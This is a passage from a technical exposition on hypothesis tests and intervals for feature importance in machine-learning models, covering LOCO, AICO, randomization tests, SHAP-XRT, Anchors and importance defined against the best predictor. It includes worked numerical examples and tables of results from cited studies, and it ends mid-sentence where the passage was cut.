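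The normal approximation can fail when a feature is useless, because the two models may predict almost the same thing, so the differences and their variance nearly vanish. Rinaldo and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to every difference, which makes the interval slightly wider. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes the same problem in using LOCO to test whether a feature adds any information, and notes that one fix, refitting on an independent dataset, greatly reduces power. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) instead proposes a sign or Wilcoxon test on the paired errors, since these tests don't need a variance estimate.

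### Five real variables among 500

Lei and colleagues tried LOCO on simulated data with 200 observations and 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. They fitted the *lasso*, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on the first 100 observations. It kept 17 variables, the five relevant ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn and used the other 100 observations to compute an interval for each median difference. The intervals for the five relevant variables lay well above zero, and those for the other 12 lay around zero.

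To limit the probability of any miss among the 17 intervals to 10%, they computed each one at level $1-0.1/17$, about 99.4%. They used the Wilcoxon test, so strictly speaking the result depends on the differences being symmetric. The sign test would have avoided that assumption with moderately wider intervals, from the 36th ordered value to the 65th instead of from the 40th to the 61st.

The lasso happened to keep all five real variables. If it had dropped one, that variable would have had no interval, because LOCO as used here covers only the variables selected using the first half of the data. *LOCO* (Tibshirani, 2018), a talk on the method's strengths and weaknesses, shows results for several algorithms on similar data. A sparse additive model, which fits a separate curve to each variable it keeps, kept the five real variables and three others. A random forest selected 20 variables, but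 only three were real. Each set of intervals was valid for its own algorithm, but an analyst who used only the forest would have learned nothing about the two real variables it missed.

Tibshirani considers the dependence on the training half the biggest unsolved weakness. The interval describes only the two models the hospital happened to train. In the two-feature example, suppose training on the first half gives $g = 0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and refitting without $X_2$ gives $x_1$. The mean LOCO difference for $X_2$, in squared error, is then $1-1.05=-0.05$, so dropping the feature improves the prediction. If the first half had produced $f=x_1$ instead, the difference would be 0.

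Splitting the data many times does not solve this, because each split gives an interval for a different quantity and there is no obvious way to combine them. In 2018, Tibshirani called distribution-free inference about the procedure itself an open problem. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) is part of a line of work that avoids the split by building LOCO intervals into the training of an ensemble. The dependence on one split also has an advantage, since a hospital that has already chosen its model may want to know only about that model.

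### An interval for one new patient

The median and mean describe the whole population. Lei and colleagues also construct an interval for the difference in error for one new patient, whose outcome is still unknown. They start from a *conformal prediction set*, a range of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the hospital has 99 patients it did not use to train its models. It computes the absolute error of the full model on each of them and finds the 90th smallest, say 2. The error for a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is at most 2 with probability at least 90%. If the model predicts 10 for this patient, the prediction set runs from 8 to 12. The proof uses only the ranks, so it works for any model and any distribution.

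The hospital then calculates the difference in error for every outcome in that range. Suppose the model without the gene predicts 13. If the true outcome is anywhere from 8 to 10, the difference is 3, and if it is 12, the difference is $1-2=-1$. The interval for the difference therefore runs from −1 to 3. It contains the true difference whenever the prediction set contains the true outcome, which happens at least 90% of the time. Every gene's interval is based on the same prediction set, so there is at least a 90% probability that all the intervals contain their true differences at once. The hospital therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, and it can choose which gene to look at after seeing the intervals.

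This gain comes with low sensitivity. In the example, if the smaller model had predicted 15, the interval would have run from 1 to 5 and excluded zero. In general, the interval lies above zero only if removing the gene moves the prediction by more than the width of the prediction set, which is 4 here. Smaller effects will go undetected however many patients the hospital has, because a single patient's outcome remains uncertain even with a perfect model.

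Lei and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,000 simulated observations and six features. Three of the features affect the outcome, two of them over only half their range. Many intervals for these three lie above zero, just where the feature has a strong effect, while all the intervals for the other three contain zero. The plotted data were presumably much less noisy than the paper states. With the stated noise variance of 1, a 90% prediction set would need a half-width of about 1.6, but no feature moves the prediction by more than about 1, so every interval would contain zero.

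The 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in ten has a rare tumour whose course is hard to predict, the intervals might hold for 95% of the common cases and only 45% of the rare ones, and still average 90%. The proof does not apply to the rare group alone because their errors tend to be larger than those of the 99 patients, so a new error from this group is not equally likely to have any rank. According to Lei and colleagues, no interval of finite length can guarantee coverage at each point without further assumptions about the data and the model. They suggest reading the plotted intervals only loosely as statements about particular points.

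### Masking the feature instead

LOCO requires another round of training for every feature. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) avoids this by *masking*, which means replacing the feature with a fixed reference value and running the existing model again. For a continuous feature, the reference value is the mean in the training data. For a categorical feature, it is the most common value other than the case's own, so a yes/no feature always flips. The rise in the model's error on each test case is the feature's effect on that case, and the median effect across test cases is the feature's importance score.

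AICO's test counts the positive effects, as LOCO's sign test does, but uses a random draw in borderline cases to make its error rate exact. With 100 test cases, rejecting the null hypothesis at 59 or more positive effects gives an error rate of 4.4%, and rejecting at 58 or more gives 6.7%. To get exactly 5%, AICO always rejects at 59 or more and rejects with probability 0.26 at exactly 58. The one-sided 95% interval is also randomized, starting at the 42nd ordered effect about three times in four and at the 43rd otherwise. To avoid letting a random draw settle whether a feature matters, Giesecke and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value as a range, here from 0.044 to 0.067, and leaving the borderline case undecided. With thousands of test cases, the range becomes too narrow to matter.

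The error rate is exactly 5% only if the median effect is exactly zero, and it is lower if masking the feature tends to improve the predictions. The proof also assumes that the effects have a continuous distribution. This assumption fails if, for example, a decision tree never uses a feature, because masking it changes nothing and every effect is exactly zero. AICO still handles this case correctly. It counts zeros as not positive, so it never rejects the null hypothesis, and the two-sided interval shrinks to the single point zero. This happened for three irrelevant features in a classification experiment by Giesecke and colleagues.

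Zeros matter if the model uses a feature only occasionally. Suppose masking changes a loan model's error for 50 of 1,000 applicants, increasing it for 45 and reducing it for 5. AICO counts 45 positive effects out of 1,000 and finds no evidence that the feature matters. Giesecke and colleagues mention the alternative of dropping ties (the zeros), which makes the count 45 out of 50 and the p-value about two in a billion. That version tests whether masking increases the error more often than it reduces it among the applicants it affects, which is probably closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

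### How AICO compares with its rivals

Giesecke and colleagues tested AICO on simulated data with 19 features, 12 of which affect the outcome. Two of the 12 have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, as do two of the seven irrelevant features. Some of the relevant features have nonlinear effects, and features 4 and 5 affect the outcome only through their product. The team ran ten trials, each time training a neural network on a million cases and testing it on another 500,000. AICO identified all 12 relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones in all ten trials.

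They then ran 1,000 trials with 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases, comparing AICO with LOCO and with two tests that need a model of how the features are distributed. These are the conditional permutation test (CPT) and the holdout randomization test (HRT). All four found every real feature in every trial, so the comparison doesn't show which has the most power. They differed in how often they reported the seven irrelevant features, as totals over the 7,000 chances show:

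| Test | Irrelevant features reported at the 5% level | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| HRT | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| CPT | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| LOCO | 10.3% | 5.3% |

A test at the 5% level may report up to 5% of irrelevant features, so HRT behaved almost exactly as it should. AICO's figure is lower probably because masking an irrelevant feature removes a little noise from the network's prediction, which pushes the median effect below zero and the error rate below 5%. The lower figure does not mean that AICO is more accurate.

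LOCO's 10.3% is consistent with its guarantee. LOCO compares two separately trained networks, and the one without the feature can turn out slightly worse by chance. The median difference is then positive, and LOCO correctly reports it, even though the difference comes from chance in training and not from the feature. Giesecke and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and found the problem to be worse when the network predicted a yes-or-no outcome. In ten such trials, LOCO reported irrelevant features in 33 of 70 possible cases.

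AICO's results also describe the model, not necessarily the world. In the two-feature example, masking $X_2$ at its mean increases the squared error of $g$ in about 56% of cases. With 10,000 test cases, AICO would almost certainly report $X_2$ as significant, which is correct for $g$ even though a predictor that has $X_1$ does not need $X_2$. To check the guarantee as it applies to the model, Giesecke and colleagues kept only networks for which the median effect of an irrelevant feature was estimated at zero or less, and tested each one on 10,000 fresh samples. The average rejection rate stayed below 5% for every feature.

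Masking, like shuffling, creates unusual inputs. When the team masks one of the two correlated irrelevant features at its mean, the other keeps its real value, and this combination is rare in the network's training data. In 2,000 further trials, AICO selected each of these two features about 6% of the time, but none of the other five more than twice. The team then predicted each feature's reference value from the other features and averaged three networks instead of using one. After these changes, AICO selected the two features once in total in 2,000 trials.

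### The mask affects the answer

An analyst can also measure what a feature contributes alone by masking every feature and then restoring one. In the simulation, features 4 and 5 enter the outcome as $2x_4x_5$, and both have a mean of zero. The term is $2\times0\times0=0$ with both masked and $2\times x_4\times0=0$ with feature 4 restored. Even a perfect model would therefore show no effect for either feature, and AICO never found them with this version. Masking one feature while the other keeps its value reveals them, because the term then changes from $2x_4x_5$ to zero.

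*iLOCO* (2025) measures the interaction between two features directly by refitting the model without each one and without both. It adds the rises in error from removing each feature alone, then subtracts the rise from removing both. If the best predictors are available and the error is squared, removing feature 4, feature 5 or both raises the error by 4 each time, so the score is $4+4-4=4$. For two independent features whose effects add up, the rises cancel and the score is zero. The method splits the data as LOCO does and uses a normal approximation for the interval.

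Scores for features of different kinds are hard to compare. In the simulation, feature 9 takes only the values 0 and 1, and feature 12 is continuous, but both have a coefficient of 5. AICO gave feature 9 a score of 25.0, the highest of all, and feature 12 a score of 12.9. The other eight measures in the comparison, including SHAP and permutation importance, ranked feature 12 first or second and feature 9 sixth or seventh. Masking always flips feature 9, which shifts the prediction by 5, but it often changes feature 12 only slightly because that feature is already close to its mean. The difference is also partly due to AICO's use of the median, which is less sensitive than the mean to feature 12's rare extreme values. On average, masking feature 12 raises the squared error by about 42, compared with 25 for feature 9. The intervals around both medians are very narrow, but the order of the two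 features depends on how the analyst chose to mask them and on the choice of the median over the mean.

The same issue arises with real data. Giesecke and colleagues applied AICO to data on 30,000 holders of a Taiwanese credit card, using 7,500 of them to test a model that predicts default. At the 1% level, AICO found nine of the 23 features significant: repayment status in each of six months, marital status, sex and age. Marital status, sex and age had very small median effects. The amount paid in the latest month had a clearly negative median effect, so masking it improved the prediction for most cardholders.

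This does not mean that the model would do better without the payment. A few large payments probably pull the mean well above what most people pay, so replacing a typical payment with the mean makes the cardholder look safer. That improves the prediction for the majority, who do not default, and worsens it for the minority who do. A lender cares mostly about that minority, and the median does not reflect how large their losses are, so an interval for the mean effect would be more useful.

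All these methods require independent test cases, even though they assume little about distributions. In a second application, Giesecke and colleagues used about five million monthly records of 117,523 mortgages in the Los Angeles area. Because the months of one mortgage are related, they averaged the errors within each mortgage and treated the mortgages as independent. The market mortgage rate ranked second in importance among 28 variables, with a p-value of about $10^{-65}$. But that rate is the same for every borrower in a given month, and the test period ran only from 2010 to 2022. If the model was right or wrong about one period of low rates, it was right or wrong for thousands of borrowers at once. The sign test counts each of those borrowers as an independent case, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

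## Which inputs mattered to a single prediction?

LOCO and AICO measure changes in a model's error, so they need cases with known outcomes. An oncologist who receives a model's treatment recommendation for a new patient doesn't have an outcome yet, but wants to know which genes produced the recommendation. Burns and colleagues treat this as a multiple-testing problem. They run one test for each gene, or group of genes, and aim to limit the FDR of the list the oncologist receives.

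### A null hypothesis about the model's output

Statisticians often test for *conditional independence*, meaning that a gene adds no information about the outcome once we know the other genes. That null hypothesis makes sense for a patient's survival but not for a model's output. A neural network's output is a fixed function of all its inputs, and changing any gene will normally change it, if only in the sixth decimal place. The null hypothesis is therefore false for every gene, and a powerful enough test would reject it each time.

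Burns and colleagues instead ask whether the output is surprising. They replace the gene's value with random draws from a reference distribution $Q$, which may depend on the patient's other genes, and rerun the model. The null hypothesis is that the actual output comes from the same distribution as the outputs after a redraw, or from one that tends to give lower values. The gene counts as important if this hypothesis is false.

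By this definition, importance depends on the patient as well as the model. Suppose the model's output is the level of gene A, and $Q$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For a patient with a level of 3, only about one redraw in 740 gives a higher output, so the test identifies gene A as important. For a patient with a level of 0.1, 46% of redraws give a higher output, so the test does not identify gene A as important, even though the model uses no other gene.

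The choice of $Q$ matters just as much. If $Q$ is the gene's true distribution given the other genes, every patient's value is a draw from $Q$. A test at the 5% level will then flag the gene in at most 5% of patients, however heavily the model relies on it. Burns and colleagues want $Q$ to be *uninformative*, like background that replaces an object in a photograph. They also want the redrawn inputs to resemble real data, to avoid the extrapolation that distorts shuffle scores.

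### The Interpretability Randomization Test

The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) has four steps:

1. Run the model on the patient's data and record the output $t$.
2. For each gene, draw $K$ replacement values from $Q$, leave the other genes alone, and record the outputs $\tilde t_1,\dots,\tilde t_K$.
3. Compute the gene's p-value,
$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\tilde t_k\ge t\}}{K+1}.$$
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values and report the genes that pass.

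The p-value is valid for any $K$ by the same rank argument used in conformal prediction. If the actual output comes from the same distribution as the redrawn ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ outputs. The 1 in the numerator counts the actual output, and without it the p-value could be zero.

Suppose the model gives a treatment a score of 0.82, and the oncologist tests ten genes with 100 redraws each and a target FDR of 20%. For one gene, two redraws give a score of at least 0.82, so its p-value is $3/101\approx0.030$. For the other genes, the counts are 0, 4, 9, 20 and five numbers above 40. The sorted p-values are 0.010, 0.030, 0.050, 0.099, 0.208 and five above 0.4. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with limits that start at 0.02 and rise by 0.02 each time. The third p-value is the last one below its limit, so the oncologist gets a list of three genes. The whole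 procedure takes 1,001 runs of the model.

With 100 redraws, no p-value can be smaller than 1/101, or about 0.0099. This hardly matters with ten genes. With 100 genes, however, the limits rise in steps of 0.002, and the first four are below 0.0099, so the test selects either no genes or at least five. If the p-values depend on one another in ways that Benjamini–Hochberg does not allow for, the oncologist can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter alternative that Burns and colleagues name.

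### The One-Shot Feature Test

If each redraw requires a large generative model, thousands of redraws per feature take too long. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) makes do with one. For each feature $i$, it draws one replacement value and computes the difference $z_i=t-\tilde t_i$ between the actual output and the new one. It then finds the smallest threshold $z$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{i:z_i\le -z\}}{\#\{i:z_i\ge z\}}\le\alpha,$$

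where $\alpha$ is the target FDR, and reports every feature whose difference is at least $z$. The rule comes from *knockoffs*, a method for finding the features that matter in a population.

The rule works because, if the null hypothesis holds with equal distributions, the actual and redrawn outputs are interchangeable, so their difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 12 differences are 0.5 or more and one is −0.5 or less. The estimated share of false findings is $(1+1)/12\approx17\%$, which meets a 20% target. If lowering the threshold to 0.4 gives 14 positive and two negative differences, the share is $3/14\approx21\%$, which is too high.

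Because of the extra 1, a 20% target requires at least five reported features ($1/5=20\%$), and a 5% target requires at least 20. The OSFT therefore can't return a list of three genes for one patient at either target. It is better suited to pooling features from many predictions.

The proof requires the differences to be independent, but they often aren't, because all the differences for one input start from the same output $t$ and the model may combine features. Burns and colleagues prove a weaker limit of $N\alpha$ for independent inputs with at most $N$ tested features each. With five features per input and a 20% target, this limit is 100% and therefore guarantees nothing.

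### Error rates in simulations

Burns and colleagues checked both tests on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. Each feature had a 30% chance of coming from a normal distribution centred at 4. Otherwise it came from $Q$, which was centred at 0 when the features were independent and at a weighted sum of the preceding features when they were correlated. One model was a neural network that had learned to add up the sizes of 25 features. The other was a discontinuous model whose output increased only when both features in one of its 50 pairs were at least 3 in size. The target FDR was 20%, and the IRT used 100 redraws.

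| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Independent | Discontinuous | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |
| Correlated | Discontinuous | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The 13.9% is very close to what theory predicts. When the tests are independent, Benjamini–Hochberg holds the FDR at the target times the share of unimportant features, here $0.2\times0.7=14\%$. Only the OSFT's FDR, at 21.2%, exceeded the 20% target. The network only approximates a sum, so its differences may not have been quite independent. A two-sided version of the test, which looks for changes in either direction, had an FDR of 18.9%.

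On the discontinuous model with independent features, the IRT found less than half as many important features as the OSFT. The small number of redraws is a likely reason. With 100 features and 100 redraws, the IRT must report at least five features or none, and only seven or eight matter for a typical input.

The near-zero power with correlated features probably has another cause. The weighted sums grow along the list of features, so for many features $Q$ is centred well beyond 3 in either direction. A redrawn value then passes the model's threshold as the actual one did, so the output does not change. The scoring still counted such a feature as important if its value came from the distribution centred at 4. The low power therefore partly reflects a mismatch between how the simulation defines importance and what the model responds to.

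Burns and colleagues compared the two tests with LIME and SHAP, giving LIME and SHAP the best possible cutoff at each error rate. The two tests still had more power in most settings, and similar power for the neural network with independent features. However, the tests used the exact $Q$ that determined which answers were right, while LIME and SHAP ran with their default settings.

### A false finding in a patch of sky

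On real data nobody knows the right answers, and $Q$ is itself a trained model. Burns and colleagues applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier, with 50 ImageNet photographs. They drew boxes around objects, parts of objects and pieces of background, and an *inpainting* model filled each box with plausible new content. At a 20% target, the test selected 72 of these 222 hand-chosen patches and 50 of another 169 chosen by software. With 222 patches in 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the weaker limit of $N\alpha$ is at least 100%. The 20% is therefore a proved error rate only if the differences are independent.

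The selections also depend on exactly where the boxes are. Burns and colleagues moved the software's boxes diagonally by one pixel in each of four directions and repeated the test. The average overlap between two lists, measured as shared patches divided by all distinct patches, was 0.749. With that overlap, two lists of 50 patches would share about 43. Replacing one selection in seven is a lot for a one-pixel shift, which hardly changes what a box contains.

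One photograph shows how a poor inpainting model can produce a misleading finding. The classifier gave the label "airship" a probability of 0.970. When the inpainting model replaced the airship with realistic sky, the probability fell to 0.052, and the test rightly selected that patch. But the test also selected an arbitrary patch of sky, because its replacement looked unrealistic and lowered the probability to 0.811. The classifier was probably reacting to the strange new content rather than the loss of the sky. Strictly speaking, the test made no error, because the output did change under the $Q$ it was given. A stricter FDR target would not reliably prevent this problem, but it is visible in the altered photograph.

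For text, a language model can supply the replacement words. Burns and colleagues ran the OSFT on 95,518 word fragments from 1,000 film reviews at a 15% target, and it selected about 4% of the fragments. In one sarcastic review that the classifier wrongly took for praise, the selected words included "entertaining", "wonderful" and "truly". This suggests that the classifier took the compliments literally.

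### Inputs that can stand in for each other

Both tests change one feature while the rest stay in place. In a photograph of two impalas, the classifier's probability for "impala" fell from 0.904 to 0.307 when the inpainting model removed the animal on the right, but only to 0.898 when it removed the one on the left. The OSFT selected only the animal on the right, while LIME selected only the one on the left. If both animals had been equally easy to recognise, removing either one might have changed nothing, and the test would have selected neither. LOCO has the same problem with duplicate features.

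*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by testing a feature against different sets of known features. For a feature $j$ and a set $C$ of other features, the null hypothesis is that fixing $j$ at its actual value makes no difference to the distribution of the model's output when the features in $C$ are fixed and the rest are random. The test draws the random features with $j$ fixed and records the output. It then draws them $K$ times without fixing $j$ and computes the p-value by the IRT's formula. If $C$ contains all the other features, the procedure is the IRT.

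These comparisons are also the ones that Shapley values average. Let $\gamma$ be the average rise in output from fixing $j$, and suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1. With one draw per output, the chance that an output without $j$ is at least as high as the output with $j$ can't exceed $1-\gamma$. The expected p-value is therefore at most

$$\frac{1+K(1-\gamma)}{K+1}=1-\frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma .$$

A valid way to combine the p-values for all sets $C$ is to average them with the Shapley weights and double the result. With many redraws, the expected combined p-value for a feature with Shapley value $\phi$ is then at most $2(1-\phi)$, which is 0.05 when $\phi$ is 0.975. Teneggi and colleagues imagine a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and ask which of these a doctor should report. The bound is above 1 for all four, so the Shapley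 values alone do not justify calling any of them significant.

The four features may still be important. Teneggi and colleagues trained a network to find malaria-infected cells in images of blood and divided each image into quarters. When one quarter contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its tests rejected the null hypothesis. When two quarters contained infected cells, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5, and its tests rejected the null hypothesis only in the four cases where the other infected quarter was hidden. The bound for a Shapley value of 0.5 is $2(1-0.5)=1$, so the Shapley value can't establish that the quarter matters, even though it does.

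Averaging is a weak way to combine these results, because four large p-values keep the average high even when the other four are tiny. Multiplying the smallest of the eight by eight is also valid and would give a significant result here with enough redraws. The experiment only illustrates the method, because it filled hidden quarters with the average training image, while the theory requires random draws that fit the visible part. With many features, there are also too many sets to test in practice, a problem shared by exact Shapley values.

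### Rules that keep the prediction the same

An explanation can also list inputs that are enough to determine the prediction. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) search for short rules of this kind. In one of their examples, a film-review classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". If a sentence contains both, the classifier will almost always label it positive, whatever the other words are.

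The rule's *precision* is the share of random variations satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original. The search keeps querying the model until it is confident that the precision is high enough:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\text{precision}\ge\tau\bigr)\ge1-\delta,$$

with $\tau=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$ in the paper. For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 random variations can be enough. If the true precision were below 95%, the chance that all 59 would get the same prediction would be less than $0.95^{59}\approx4.8\%$.

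The search needs more queries because it compares many rules. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. A *bandit* algorithm allocates more queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The search returns the passing rule that applies to the most cases.

On three tabular datasets with three models each, the anchors' average precision on new data was between 93.4% and 99.7%. It fell slightly below 95% in two of the nine combinations, both for a dataset on reoffending. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the artificial variations, not real people. In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for an income model predicted the model's answer for 43% of new cases and were right every time. Those who had seen a LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases but were right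 only 68% of the time.

A rule that repeats every detail of the original case has a precision of 100% but explains nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained an anchor with nine conditions, including country, race, marital status and occupation, for a man whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, close to the model's dividing line. An anchor also doesn't show that every condition in it is necessary, so it can't replace a test of each feature.

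*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) instead fixes the size of the explanation and minimizes its error. The explanation is a linear formula with at most $k$ terms that exactly reproduces the model's prediction for one case. If the model predicts an interest rate of 8% for an applicant, the formula might add −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. Its *relevance error* is the average squared difference, on a standard scale, between the model's prediction for this applicant and its predictions for variations of the applicant to which the formula also gives 8%.

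Minimizing this error exactly is intractable in general for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues instead minimize the *fidelity error*, the average squared gap between the formula and the model over all variations. They prove that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error, where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the variations closer to the original. With four terms ($k=4$) and a fidelity error of 0.02, the bound is 0.024 at $\sigma=3$ but 0.32 at $\sigma=0$, so the bound is informative only for fairly local explanations. The method had a lower relevance error than LIME in all their experiments.

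The guarantee assumes nothing about the model's internal structure, but the user has to accept the artificial variations it relies on. Each yes-or-no feature is flipped independently, with a probability of about 4.7% at $\sigma=3$. This ignores correlations between features, so some variations may describe applicants who could not exist.

### Intervals for sampling error

Slack and colleagues attach credible intervals to LIME and SHAP scores to account for the error from querying the model too few times. To test the intervals, they computed 95% intervals from 100 random variations of each input and treated the scores from 10,000 variations as the true scores. Across 13 sets of tabular data and images, the intervals contained the true scores 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for LIME and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time for SHAP. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many queries. A formula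 in the paper estimates in advance how many queries are needed. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required.

Rankings can need far more queries than scores. Goldwasser and Hooker estimate how many samples per feature it takes to confirm the order of two SHAP scores:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\text{gap}}\right)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$$

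at the 5% level, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the individual samples. If both are 0.2, a gap of 0.02 between the scores takes about 770 samples and a gap of 0.01 takes about 3,100. An exact tie can never be resolved.

An analyst also can't keep sampling until the result becomes significant, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false finding. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One is a *sequential* test, which allows repeated looks. The other discards the old samples for any pair of features that fails the test. The sequential test could not confirm the order of the top five features at the 10% level on any of their five datasets within its budget.

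With unlimited queries, all these intervals shrink to a point, but that point may describe the model wrongly. LIME's target is the best-fitting linear model around the input, and the user decides what "around" means by setting a *bandwidth*, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change of bandwidth changed the sign of 20% of the LIME coefficients for a random forest trained on the German Credit data. With enough queries, an analyst could get a narrow interval above zero for such a coefficient at one bandwidth and a narrow interval below zero at the other, and both would be correct for their own targets. Slack and colleagues report a separate measure of how badly the linear model fits, which can help the user detect a missed curve but not choose a bandwidth.

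SHAP has a similar problem because its scores depend on the distribution of the features. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) computes the range of a SHAP score over all feature distributions plausible given a sample. In a housing example with a sample of 0.4% of the data, median income and closeness to the ocean were the top two features under every plausible distribution. But their ranges overlapped, so their order might depend on which distribution was right. More data about houses would narrow these ranges, but more queries to the model would not.

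The order of two features' scores can be certain even when their ranges overlap. For example, if one score can range from 0.2 to 0.4 and another from 0.1 to 0.3, but both always rise and fall by the same amount, the first is always 0.1 higher. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes this point about uncertainty in the values that a decision tree predicts at its endpoints, or *leaves*. It recommends calculating the smallest possible difference between two scores under the same leaf values and treating the order as settled if that difference is positive. The calculation needs access to the tree's leaves, so it does not work for a model that the analyst can only query.

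## How important is a feature for the best possible predictor?

A hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test wants to know how much accuracy it would lose without the test, even with the best possible model. It cares much less about how one particular model uses the test. LOCO doesn't measure this loss directly, because its interval describes only the two models the hospital trained. Williamson and colleagues define importance by the best possible predictor and show when ordinary machine-learning models can stand in for it.

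### Three measures of performance

Let $V(f)$ be the predictive performance of a function $f$ in the whole population, with higher values being better. Let $f_0$ be the best predictor that uses all the features and $f_{0,-j}$ the best one that does without feature $j$. The importance of the feature is

$$\psi_j = V(f_0)-V(f_{0,-j}).$$

This can't be negative, because the best predictor is free to ignore a feature. The definition works equally well for a group of features. The analyst chooses the measure $V$, and three choices are common:

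- $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, $1-\mathbb{E}(Y-f(X))^2/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$.
- Accuracy is the probability that a yes-or-no prediction is right.
- AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it.

In the example with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, $Y$ has variance 2. Leaving out $X_1$ raises the squared error by 0.19, so its $R^2$ importance is $0.19/2=0.095$.

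The three measures can disagree about whether a feature matters. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene variant, and 90% of carriers have a disease compared with 60% of the others. If the hospital has no other information, the most accurate prediction is "yes" for everybody, whether or not it knows who carries the variant. Accuracy stays at 75%, so the variant has zero importance by that measure. But knowing who carries it raises $R^2$ from 0 to 0.12 and AUC from 0.5 to 0.7.

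### Why a fitted model can stand in for the best one

The simplest way to estimate $\psi_j$ is to train one model with the feature and another without it, then subtract the second model's performance from the first's. Statisticians usually distrust such *plug-in* estimates because flexible models learn slowly and their errors carry over into the estimate. Here the errors mostly cancel because $f_0$ is the best possible predictor.

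Suppose a fitted model's predictions differ from those of $f_0$ by an amount $d(X)$. Among patients with the same features, the remaining error $Y-f_0(X)$ averages zero, so its product with $d(X)$ also averages zero. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-\hat f(X))^2=\mathbb{E}(Y-f_0(X))^2+\mathbb{E}\,d(X)^2.$$

A model that is typically off by 0.1 raises the mean squared error by only 0.01, because the error is squared. Other measures that are smooth near their maximum behave the same way. Their slope is zero at the maximum, so a small error in the model lowers them very little.

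The sampling error of the estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of patients. The bias shrinks like the square of the model error, so it becomes negligible relative to the sampling error only if the model error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The values in the table come from assuming that the model error is exactly $n^{-0.3}$ or $n^{-0.2}$ and the sampling error is exactly $n^{-1/2}$.

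| Patients | Model error | Bias | Sampling error | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $n^{-0.3}$ | 0.004 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 10,000 | $n^{-0.2}$ | 0.025 | 0.01 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | $n^{-0.3}$ | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | $n^{-0.2}$ | 0.004 | 0.001 | 2% |

With the slower model, more data makes the interval less reliable, because the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. The problem may be smaller in practice, because importance is the difference between two models' performance. If both models fall about equally short of the best predictor, their biases roughly cancel, though this isn't guaranteed.

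Accuracy needs an extra condition because a small change in an estimated probability can flip a yes-or-no prediction. If a model's estimated probabilities are off by at most $t$, it can only make the wrong choice for patients whose true probability is within $t$ of one half. Each of these mistakes lowers the expected accuracy for that patient by at most $2t$. Under the *margin condition*, the share of such patients is at most $\kappa t$ for some constant $\kappa$, so the total loss in accuracy is at most $2\kappa t^2$, which is again a squared error. The condition fails when many patients have probabilities very close to one half. AUC needs a similar condition for pairs of patients with nearly equal probabilities. For both measures, the proof also requires the model's largest error, not just its typical error, to shrink fast enough.

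Some targets need a further correction, known as *debiasing*. Suppose the hospital wants to know how much a gene helps doctors choose between two treatments. Performance is then the average outcome if every patient received the recommended treatment. Nobody observes the outcome of a treatment that a patient didn't receive, so the analyst has to predict it, and errors in those predictions carry over into the estimate. To correct for them, the analyst takes each patient who received the recommended treatment, subtracts the predicted outcome from the actual one, and divides by that patient's probability of receiving the treatment. The analyst adds up these numbers, divides by the total number of patients, and adds the result to the estimate. If the predictions are all 2 points too low, this adds 2 points on average. The method still requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment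 and the outcome.

### The interval and cross-fitting

For accuracy, the interval takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that among 1,000 test patients, only the full model is right about 70 and only the model without the gene is right about 30. Both are right or both are wrong about the rest. The estimated importance is $(70-30)/1000=0.04$. The individual differences of 1, −1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.314, so the 95% interval is

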